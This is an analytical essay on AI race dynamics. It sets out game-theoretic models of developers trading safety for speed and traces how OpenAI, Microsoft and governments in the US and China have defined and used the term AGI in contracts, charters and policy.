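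### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. The race works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, from *s* = 0 (none) to *s* = 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score finishes first, and the race ends.
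4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and is in effect the loss from coming second. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

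Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

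More teams and more enmity between them make this race more dangerous. A larger µ makes it safer, because dropping precautions rarely changes who wins when teams differ greatly in capability.

Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, and the race is always safest when teams don't know even their own. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow. Which of these two cases is more dangerous depends on µ and *e*.

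The effect of adding teams can also reverse as µ rises. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%. If µ is 6, the same change lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

### An illustration: one race with two different prizes

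Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.6, and both know it. These numbers are invented. Only the loss from coming second differs between the two versions.

In the first version, a team that loses the race gets nothing (*e* = 1). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.4. The runner-up could beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and it would, because an almost 20% chance of success is better than losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, where it wins even if the runner-up takes no precautions, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

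In the second version the loss is small (*e* = 0.2). The leader takes every precaution, which gives it a score of −0.1. The runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.7, but its expected payoff would be about 0.7. It gets 0.8 by letting the leader win, so it doesn't try to win, and the chance of disaster is zero.

The pattern also holds on average. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams with random capabilities between 0 and 1, calculated with the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

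| What each team knows | Small loss from coming second (*e* = 0.2) | Total loss (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 44% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 19% | 67% |

The case where losing the race means a small loss fits a race to an average-human system that rivals can soon match. The case where it means a total loss fits a race to a system that lets its owner dominate rivals. The percentages mean little, since nobody knows how much a given precaution slows a team down. The model also leaves out the possibility that a disaster is worse than losing everything to a rival, which would make teams more careful.

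### Paying to compete

The teams in this model enter the race for free, whereas real developers spend billions of dollars. Economists call a competition an "all-pay contest" if even the losers pay to take part. Suppose a team invests *x*, its rival invests *y*, and the team wins with probability *ax*/(*b* + *x* + *y*), where *a* is the best chance its technology allows and *b* is the difficulty of the task. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs *u*.

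A team that wants the best chance of winning without losing money on average will invest up to *a*/*u* − *b* − *y*. The team with the highest *a*/*u* − *b* can therefore invest enough to keep the others out. If *a* is 0.5, *u* is 0.1 and *b* is 2, this team invests 3 units and has a 30% chance of success. If the task is harder and *b* is 5, nobody enters. A distant superhuman goal could therefore discourage competitors that a nearer one would attract.

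Suppose the same team, if it missed the main prize, had at best a 50% chance of winning a lesser prize worth 0.4. It would then invest 5 units instead of 3, which would raise its chance of winning the main prize to about 36%. Average-human AGI could be a lesser prize of this kind on the way to superintelligence. A company that can sell it has a reason to invest more, and the extra investment also brings superintelligence closer.

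How much a team invests also depends on its goals. With no intermediate prize, a firm that maximised profit would invest only about 1.2 units, which could allow a weaker rival to compete. A government that thought its survival depended on the result would behave more like the team that invests 3 units.

### What a definition changes

| Input | Average-human threshold | Superhuman threshold |
|---|---|---|
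| How near the finish seems | Near, or already behind us | Further off |
| What the winner gains | A valuable product and a short lead | Perhaps a decisive strategic advantage |
| What the runner-up loses | Some sales or growth until it catches up | Perhaps its independence |
| Rivals within reach | Several companies | Perhaps one or two |
| Whether anyone can tell that the race is over | Hard, because abilities are uneven | Easier if the effects are dramatic, but perhaps too late |

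*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models how nearness and stakes interact. In the model, two countries each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one. The country that finishes first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *r*, which represents risks such as war or loss of control. A careful country has a chance *h*, below one half, of beating an accelerating one.

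Accelerating while the other country stays careful is worth (0.5 − *h*) × (*A* − *B*). If this is more than *r*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If it is less than *r*, they are in a coordination game, where each is willing to stay careful as long as the other does. Suppose *h* is 0.3 and *r* is 5. If the winner gets 10 units more than the loser, accelerating is worth only 2, so the countries can both stay careful. If the difference is 100 units, accelerating is worth 20, so they race.

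Abraham and colleagues then let the race run for many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. In the 100-unit case, the temptation to accelerate exceeds the cost by 15 units, so caution becomes harder to sustain as that chance rises. If the chance is 5%, the countries will stay careful as long as doing so earns each of them about 0.8 units more per round, before AGI arrives, than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, staying careful has to earn them 15 units more. In the 10-unit case, the cost exceeds the temptation, so a higher chance of AGI arriving in each round makes caution easier to sustain.

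A race to average-human performance would be shorter than a race to superhuman performance, but the stakes would be lower. The worst case in these models is a short race with high stakes, which would happen if the interval between the two thresholds were short. Forecasts of that interval range from months to a decade. Suppose one developer reaches the average-human level six months before its rival. If the interval is also six months, the leader will have a superhuman system when its rival has just reached the average-human level. If the interval is ten years, the leader will have covered only a twentieth of the distance by then, and the rival will have years to copy, steal or rediscover whatever put the leader ahead.

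The race to the low threshold can still do harm when the interval is long. *Racing to the Precipice* counts only the winner's precautions, because its model ends the race when one developer finishes. But if many developers can build an average-human system, the runners-up will build theirs too. Five developers that each run an independent 10% risk of disaster have a 41% chance of causing at least one, although a disaster involving a human-level system might be easier to contain than one involving a superhuman system.

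Companies also cut corners for much smaller prizes than world domination. Miles Brundage gives examples in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2023 AI companies sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks. Brundage thinks better testing procedures explain part of the change and competition explains some of the rest. He also notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said the company might relax its safeguards if others did. The race models predict this behaviour when rivals are close and the loss from coming second is mostly commercial.

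### The Manhattan trap

The case for racing to a superhuman system usually assumes that the system would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing a mistake. They deliberately write about superintelligence rather than AGI. A state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whoever invented it, and several narrow systems might bring similar benefits. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up. They think superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and undermined nuclear deterrence, so that no rival could credibly threaten to retaliate.

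If it did both, a state that raced would face three dangers:

- **War:** A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.
- **Loss of control:** A system able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat the state that built it. The sudden leap that makes the advantage decisive also leaves the least time to develop controls.
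- **Concentrated power:** The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's courts, legislature and army.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could avoid the danger of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be nobody to race. It might hide the project, though one so large is unlikely to stay hidden. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, in which case the race is too close for anyone to slow down for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either. If rivals can steal the technology, the lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

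Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game above. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* expects 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better if *q* is above 1/9, so even a weak system of inspection might be enough.

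That result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Someone who thought a country could probably build superintelligence safely, and without provoking an attack, might put that payoff at 12. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice however much the two countries trusted each other. Katzke and Futerman give an example of such reasoning, in which the United States races because it thinks its own project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, but that China has a 20% chance of building superintelligence if America doesn't. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely the three dangers are, and game theory offers no way to estimate that.

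A later model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), allows for both possibilities. It assumes that a state which races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and it allows the catastrophe to be far worse than losing. For two evenly matched states, its formulas give the following results, with the harm from a catastrophe expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

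| Loss from coming second | Both states race | Each pauses if it trusts the other to | Each pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Cost below 1.6 | Cost from 1.6 to 8.9 | Cost above 8.9 |
| One-fifth as large | Never the only stable outcome | Cost below about 1 | Cost above about 1 |

This is the same comparison as in the two-team illustration, and the result goes in the same direction. Uncertainty also helps, since the 1.6 in the first row falls to 0.8 if the states are twice as unsure what it takes to succeed. But when one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race stops at the first success, and acknowledge that in reality the loser might continue.

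*The Manhattan Trap* is therefore a much weaker argument against a race to average-human AI. A rival has little reason to risk nuclear war over a system it can build itself a year later, unless it expects a superhuman one to follow almost at once. But an agreement to limit average-human AI would be harder to verify. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out, because it would need enormous data centres and no economy would yet depend on it. Average-human systems would be in use in offices, factories and armies, so inspectors would need access to a country's commercial and military secrets. Even a superintelligence project may not stand out if developers can train the system in the data centres they already use to serve customers.

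### How decisive would a lead be?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) tentatively concludes that a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. The usual assumption is that a leader would gain one by force.

Today, if two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. After AGI, output could pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so a larger economy might grow faster than a smaller one. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and grows at 10% a year at first, while the rest of the world starts at 6.7%, and each growth rate rises in proportion to that economy's output. After nine years the leader has about 86% of world output, and less than a year later it has 98%.

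Forethought considers several objections:

- Other countries can trade and grow as one bloc, so the leader needs more than half of world output to begin with. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take America to about 70%.
- No country can make everything it needs. Cutting off trade would be expensive, though a fast-growing country might recover quickly.
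- Countries that are behind can copy. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to reproduce, and buyers can take robots and chips apart.

Forethought finds the third objection fairly convincing. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would probably earn the most by helping to run factories abroad, for example in Germany, and the new robots would then be in those countries. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own companies rich. A group of allies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states might block such sales, and so might a small group that had seized power.

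This argument depends more on the range of work AI can do than on whether it matches the average person or the best one. The feedback loop requires AI to do physical work as well as desk work, and a system that did every job at an ordinary level could start it. But if several countries could build such a system, they would all start growing at about the same time, and none would gain much from being first. The superhuman threshold matters more for a single company. To outgrow the world, a company with $1 trillion of machinery would have to double it every month for nine months to pass the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Forethought first doubted that AGI could make this possible, then added a note that the relevant AI is the much more capable kind that would exist just after AI had rapidly improved itself.

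Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or reliably stop the ones that survived. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a country with a far larger economy and better conventional forces could not safely invade. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that came second would lose much less than its independence, and one of the assumptions behind *The Manhattan Trap* would be false. His argument applies only to countries with nuclear weapons, and it is harder to be confident about what a machine that outperformed whole research fields could do.

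### When nobody knows who has won

A lead can cause a war even if it would never have been decisive, because rivals act on what they believe. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that a government that fears a disarming strike may attack first, whether or not the strike is technically possible.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty about each other's intentions led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises. She therefore favours fast development, as long as rivals can see one another's progress. Brundage considers speed the danger. Some of this disagreement may arise because the collection's editors did not give contributors a common definition of AGI. Kreps has in mind a system for forecasting and planning that is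 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about rivals makes a disaster more likely, because teams that know they are nearly level may drop precautions. This seems to conflict with her case for openness, but her case concerns a different harm, that governments may panic when they don't know how they compare with their rivals. Information about whether rivals are taking precautions would help with both problems, but public test scores don't provide it.

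A vague definition of AGI makes panic more likely. Suppose a government announces that it has AGI, meaning a system that matches the median office worker. A rival government that takes AGI to mean a machine that can out-think its generals may conclude that it has only weeks to act.

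## How companies and governments have used the word AGI

For several years, deciding that an AI system was AGI could have changed what OpenAI and Microsoft were free to do. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building AGI. Under its contract with Microsoft, some of Microsoft's rights would end once AGI existed. In Washington, a congressional commission and the leaders of AI companies have used the term AGI to argue that the United States must beat China.

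### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared late AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would be agreed case by case, but OpenAI suggested a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the race models described earlier, a close runner-up gives the leader a reason to drop precautions, so a runner-up that reliably stopped competing would make the race safer.

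If AGI means average-human performance, OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI first may soon apply or may already have lapsed. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gives even odds that minimal AGI will exist by 2028. Anyone slightly more optimistic who expected DeepMind to build it would have to conclude that OpenAI should start helping Google now, provided Google counted as safety-conscious. Greg Brockman believes OpenAI has already reached AGI. On a definition loose enough to make him right, the promise has lapsed because nobody can get there before OpenAI. OpenAI could then race for superintelligence without breaking its word, even though Altman has said that many of the safety concerns arise after AGI.

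With a superhuman threshold, the promise would still apply at that later stage, but it would be much harder to keep. A company that drops out of a race to an average-human system loses sales until it catches up, while one that drops out of a race to a system that outperforms everyone may give its rival a decisive strategic advantage. The promise would do the most good in that second race, but OpenAI's investors, and probably the US government, would also press hardest there for the company to continue.

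The threshold matters less to someone who expects very fast progress. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Anthropic has forecast what Amodei calls "powerful AI" for late 2026 or early 2027. An OpenAI executive who believed that forecast, and thought Anthropic would build it first, might have concluded in 2025 that the trigger had been met even by an expert standard.

OpenAI also didn't define "success". Suppose OpenAI and two rivals are level, and there is a 90% chance that at least one of them builds AGI within two years. Each then has a 30% chance of being first. If success means being first, neither rival passes 50%, so the promise doesn't apply in the kind of close race OpenAI feared. If it means building AGI at all, both rivals might pass 50%, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to help.

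Keeping the promise might also require legal permission, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals not to compete. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a waiver from US antitrust law so that companies can coordinate.

### Does the promise still stand?

The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. It had gained some legal weight in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use. The Delaware Department of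 Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) has stronger wording, which commits the company to "using the principles" in the Charter to carry out its mission.

Neither agreement protects this promise well. OpenAI has to give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or weaken the nonprofit's control, but the list of changes that require notice doesn't include the Charter. A court would also struggle to enforce the promise, because OpenAI wrote only that the trigger "might" be a certain probability and has yet to work out the details.

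Altman's April 2026 statement of principles leaves out the promise (Euronews, 2026). Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, because OpenAI would stay in the race. But it doesn't depend on anyone deciding that AGI is near, so it could apply to a dangerous system that meets no definition of AGI. Altman also committed to being transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but the statement doesn't explain why the promise is missing.

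Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report on its mission and describe any preparations for keeping it. Until OpenAI answers, outsiders can't tell whether the promise would affect any decision.

Other safety commitments at OpenAI have had visible effects. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit board's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI also paused some training and testing when Astra approached the level of hacking ability that its safety rules class as critical. These commitments are tied to a specific ability or give a specific committee the power to act. OpenAI's promise to assist a competing project does neither, and it first requires agreement that AGI is near.

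### What the AGI clause gave Microsoft

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it needed a lot of money for computing power and would raise it by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. This restriction to pre-AGI technologies was the origin of what became known as the AGI clause. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements.

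Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In return it got a share of revenue, OpenAI's business for its Azure cloud service, and an exclusive commercial licence to OpenAI's models, which it built into products such as Bing and Office. Huxiu puts Microsoft's income from the partnership between 2023 and 2025 at about $30 billion, including $23 billion from selling computing power. But Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI, because AGI was considered too important for one company to own.

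The clause gave the two companies opposite interests in the definition. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, so a low threshold would have let it free itself from Microsoft early. Microsoft stood to gain from the highest possible threshold, and Fortune reported that it worried about a premature declaration. METR cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for one of the highest thresholds in circulation, 10% annual growth in the world economy. That figure would have suited Microsoft well, though this doesn't prove that Nadella chose it for commercial reasons.

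### The $100 billion test

The Charter's definition was too vague for a contract of this size. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement added a financial test. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This profit test doesn't compare AI with people, so it has no percentile or reference population. A narrow system might pass by discovering a few best-selling drugs, while a system that matched the median person at everything might fail if several companies sold similar ones and competition kept prices close to costs. At a profit margin of 20%, OpenAI would need total sales of $500 billion to make $100 billion in profit. The closer its rivals were, the less it could charge and the further it would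 be from AGI by this test, even if its models kept improving.

The profit test also weakened the clause's original purpose. OpenAI had wanted to keep investors from controlling AGI, but under this test nothing would count as AGI until OpenAI could pay them everything they could claim. Because the test required only the ability to make those profits, the companies could have argued over forecasts, though they were unlikely to need to soon. The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, and that Microsoft would reportedly get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that is right, the clause restricted Microsoft less than its wording suggested.

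### From an expert panel to fixed dates

The two companies rewrote the agreement in October 2025 and again in April 2026. The table compares the terms announced in OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026) with what is known of the earlier contract.

| Question | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists? | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agrees | Not mentioned |
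| How long does Microsoft's licence to models and products last? | Until AGI, with later exceptions reported | Until 2032, including models built after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| How long does Microsoft have access to confidential research methods? | Not public | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| How long does OpenAI share revenue with Microsoft? | Until 2030, according to a Microsoft statement of January 2025 | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap on the total |

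With the expert panel in place, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own, but it still stood to gain a great deal of money from a low threshold, because it would have stopped sharing revenue once the panel verified AGI. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged.

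Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI trigger with dates. Revenue payments now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and The Verge both took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The announcement doesn't cover Microsoft's access to research methods, so the old trigger could in theory still apply there, though Brockman's comments in September suggest it doesn't. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether "Welcome to the AGI era" was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

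If Brockman had made the same remark six months earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would probably have asked whether it counted as a declaration. By September the clause had ended, and he could make the remark without consequences for either company. That change may have made OpenAI more willing to use the word, but the sequence of events doesn't prove it. Astra was also much better than any model OpenAI had in March, and companies have ordinary reasons to prefer a contract that ends on a known date.

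### The call for a Manhattan Project

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multiyear government contracts. The Commission also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US military purchasing, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first.

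The Commission includes systems "as good as" humans in every cognitive domain in its definition of AGI, but adds that they would outdo the sharpest minds at every task. Because the definition mixes these two levels, an official running the programme could hardly tell when it had succeeded, whereas the physicists of the original Manhattan Project could test whether a bomb exploded.

The ambiguity also makes the proposal more persuasive than it should be. Congress had little reason to fund a machine that only equals an ordinary office worker, since several companies were already paying to build one.

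### From artificial researchers to military dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a much fuller case five months before the Commission, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His argument has four main steps:

1. By about 2027, AI will plausibly be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.
2. The leading companies will have enough chips to run the equivalent of about 100 million such researchers.
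3. These researchers will achieve a decade of progress in a year or less, and take AI from human level to superintelligence.
4. Superintelligence will transform weapons and industry so quickly that a lead of a year or two will be decisive. Aschenbrenner compares it to the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which came from having military technology 20 to 30 years ahead.

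He concluded that the US government would eventually run the effort to build superintelligence, and that AI companies had to protect their research from Chinese spies much better than they did. He also thought a comfortable lead would give the United States time to slow down for safety at the most dangerous moment.

Aschenbrenner explains how the lower level leads to the higher one, which the Commission's definition leaves out. His starting point is also narrower than any definition of AGI, because it requires expert performance in only one profession.

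The evidence for the steps is uneven. The earlier estimates of millions of artificial researchers make the second step plausible. METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic gives the third some support, though that is far less than a decade's progress in a year. The fourth is the least certain because China, unlike Iraq in 1991, has nuclear weapons, and James Fearon argues that AGI couldn't reliably disarm a nuclear power.

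Amodei reached a similar conclusion from a higher threshold in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), which he wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. He argued that if China could buy the chips, both China and the United States would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China couldn't buy them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. They might then make their lead last, because AI helps build better AI.

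Because Amodei starts with a system that is better than nearly everyone, he doesn't need a long argument about what copies of ordinary researchers could do. He also claims less than Aschenbrenner, since he presents a lasting lead only as a possibility. He wants to slow China by tightening controls on chip exports, whereas the Commission wanted to speed up its own side. In the simple race models, a wider lead lets the leader take more precautions, so export controls might make a race safer. They would make it more dangerous if China responded with a crash programme of its own or with military pressure on Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.

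In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* that Altman was still describing a race between democracies and authoritarian states, while Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips.

### A race policy without AGI

The US government has mostly accepted that it is in a race with China, but not that the race is to build AGI. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains no reference to AGI, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. In the foreword, Trump set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan focuses on energy, data centres, chip factories, lighter regulation and the spread of American models abroad.

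Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, told TIME that most people in the administration thought talk of an intelligence explosion was overblown. They therefore rejected the step that Aschenbrenner and Amodei both rely on, but still wanted to win. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued in early 2025 that China would gain economic and military benefits if it got ahead, and that unnecessary regulation would let it win. His argument applies equally to ordinary AI products and AGI.

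The previous administration had taken AGI more seriously. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began a classified planning exercise for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out how the United States and China might act. Sullivan came to think that AI might go catastrophically wrong, and that winning a race made no sense without the safety work needed to keep the result under control.

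More recently, the US government has been paying attention to the higher, superhuman threshold. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence". Officials can move from doubting superintelligence to regulating it without adopting a definition of AGI.

### Is China running the same race?

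The strongest case that China isn't racing to AGI comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy. In The Wire China in 2025, they reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably insufficient to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

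Beijing's main aim was to use AI to modernise the economy. Its AI+ Initiative promotes adoption by businesses, and the government has worked to supply large and small companies with data and computing power. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish models that anyone can download. If Beijing expected AGI to give it mastery over its rivals, it would have an obvious reason to stop these releases. The companies may have a commercial motive for them, however, since companies that are behind often give products away to weaken the leader.

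Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies, which cite the threat of Chinese AGI when they lobby. According to The Wire China, the companies have used that threat to argue for more energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. A separate 2025 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh on the subject is titled *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. One danger is that Chinese leaders could hear so often that AGI will decide the balance of power that they come to believe it and join the race.

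Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argued in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that by chasing superintelligence, the United States risked losing the more important contest to put existing AI to use across the economy and the armed forces. Jan Krikke drew the same contrast in Asia Times, comparing AI to electricity, which enriched the countries that used it well rather than any single owner.

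There are several good replies. Chinese companies do pursue AGI, even if the government has other priorities, and METR lists DeepSeek among those that have stated this aim. The Chinese government could redirect such companies if its priorities changed, and outsiders might not find out for some time. The evidence about its advisers is more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Horowitz and Kahn's argument is weaker if AI can rapidly improve itself, because the country with the best research systems might then overtake one that had spent years installing older models in its factories.

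Krikke's claim that American strategy is anchored on AGI also fits the companies better than the government. The government's Action Plan doesn't use the term, and it already prioritizes several things he recommends, such as energy and computing infrastructure.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe AGI as AI that matches or outperforms people on most cognitive tasks, "thereby creating crucial strategic advantages" for whoever gets it first. Their evidence gives good reason to doubt that China's leaders were seeking such an advantage. But if AGI means only a system that can do an ordinary person's desk work, a programme to spread capable AI through every industry is a way of pursuing it, or at least its benefits. China may be competing for average-human AI while showing much less interest in a race to superintelligence. American officials who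 fear a superintelligence race therefore can't treat China's pursuit of average-human AI as proof that one is happening.

### Did the word cause any racing?

A definition of AGI caused racing only if someone would have moved more slowly, or stayed out of the race, under a different definition. By that test, the clearest effect of the word AGI was to hold a competitor back. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", alone or with other partners. This permission was new, so Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, had accepted limits on its own AGI work under the earlier contract. It announced a superintelligence team the following month.

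Even after that change, Microsoft had to stay within limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone had declared it. The limits were far above what the leading models of the time used, so they probably had little practical effect. But the contract shows that a definition of AGI can restrain competition if companies attach obligations to it. The promise in OpenAI's Charter was another attempt to do this, but no partner could sue to enforce it.

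There is much less evidence that the word made anyone go faster. Anthropic's Amodei avoids the term AGI, yet his company competes as hard as OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that without the rivalry between the two companies, the AI boom might not have arrived so quickly. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, likewise traces a "race-like dynamic" to the split between them. The two companies' leaders don't seem to need a shared definition of AGI to want the better model. The Trump administration also pursued dominance in AI while doubting the arguments for treating AGI as decisive.

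Beliefs about what AGI would do are a more plausible cause of AI races than the choice of definition. The Wire China cites reports that the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly to stay ahead in AGI. Companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres partly because they expect human-level AI soon. According to Euronews, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and suggested sharing the technology widely so that no one has the ring. But officials also had more familiar military reasons to restrict advanced chips, and data centres also earn money from AI that meets no definition of AGI. Both decisions might have been the same if everyone had agreed to define AGI by a different percentile of human performance.

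In lobbying, the word seems to serve mostly as a justification. TIME reports that after DeepSeek's success, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told the White House that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing" and called for less regulation. His company wanted less regulation anyway. A narrow lead also fits poorly with the argument that the winner will dominate, unless AI improves so fast that a lead of a few months is enough. The Commission's recommendation likewise used AGI to justify a policy, and the policy that Washington later adopted did not rely on AGI.

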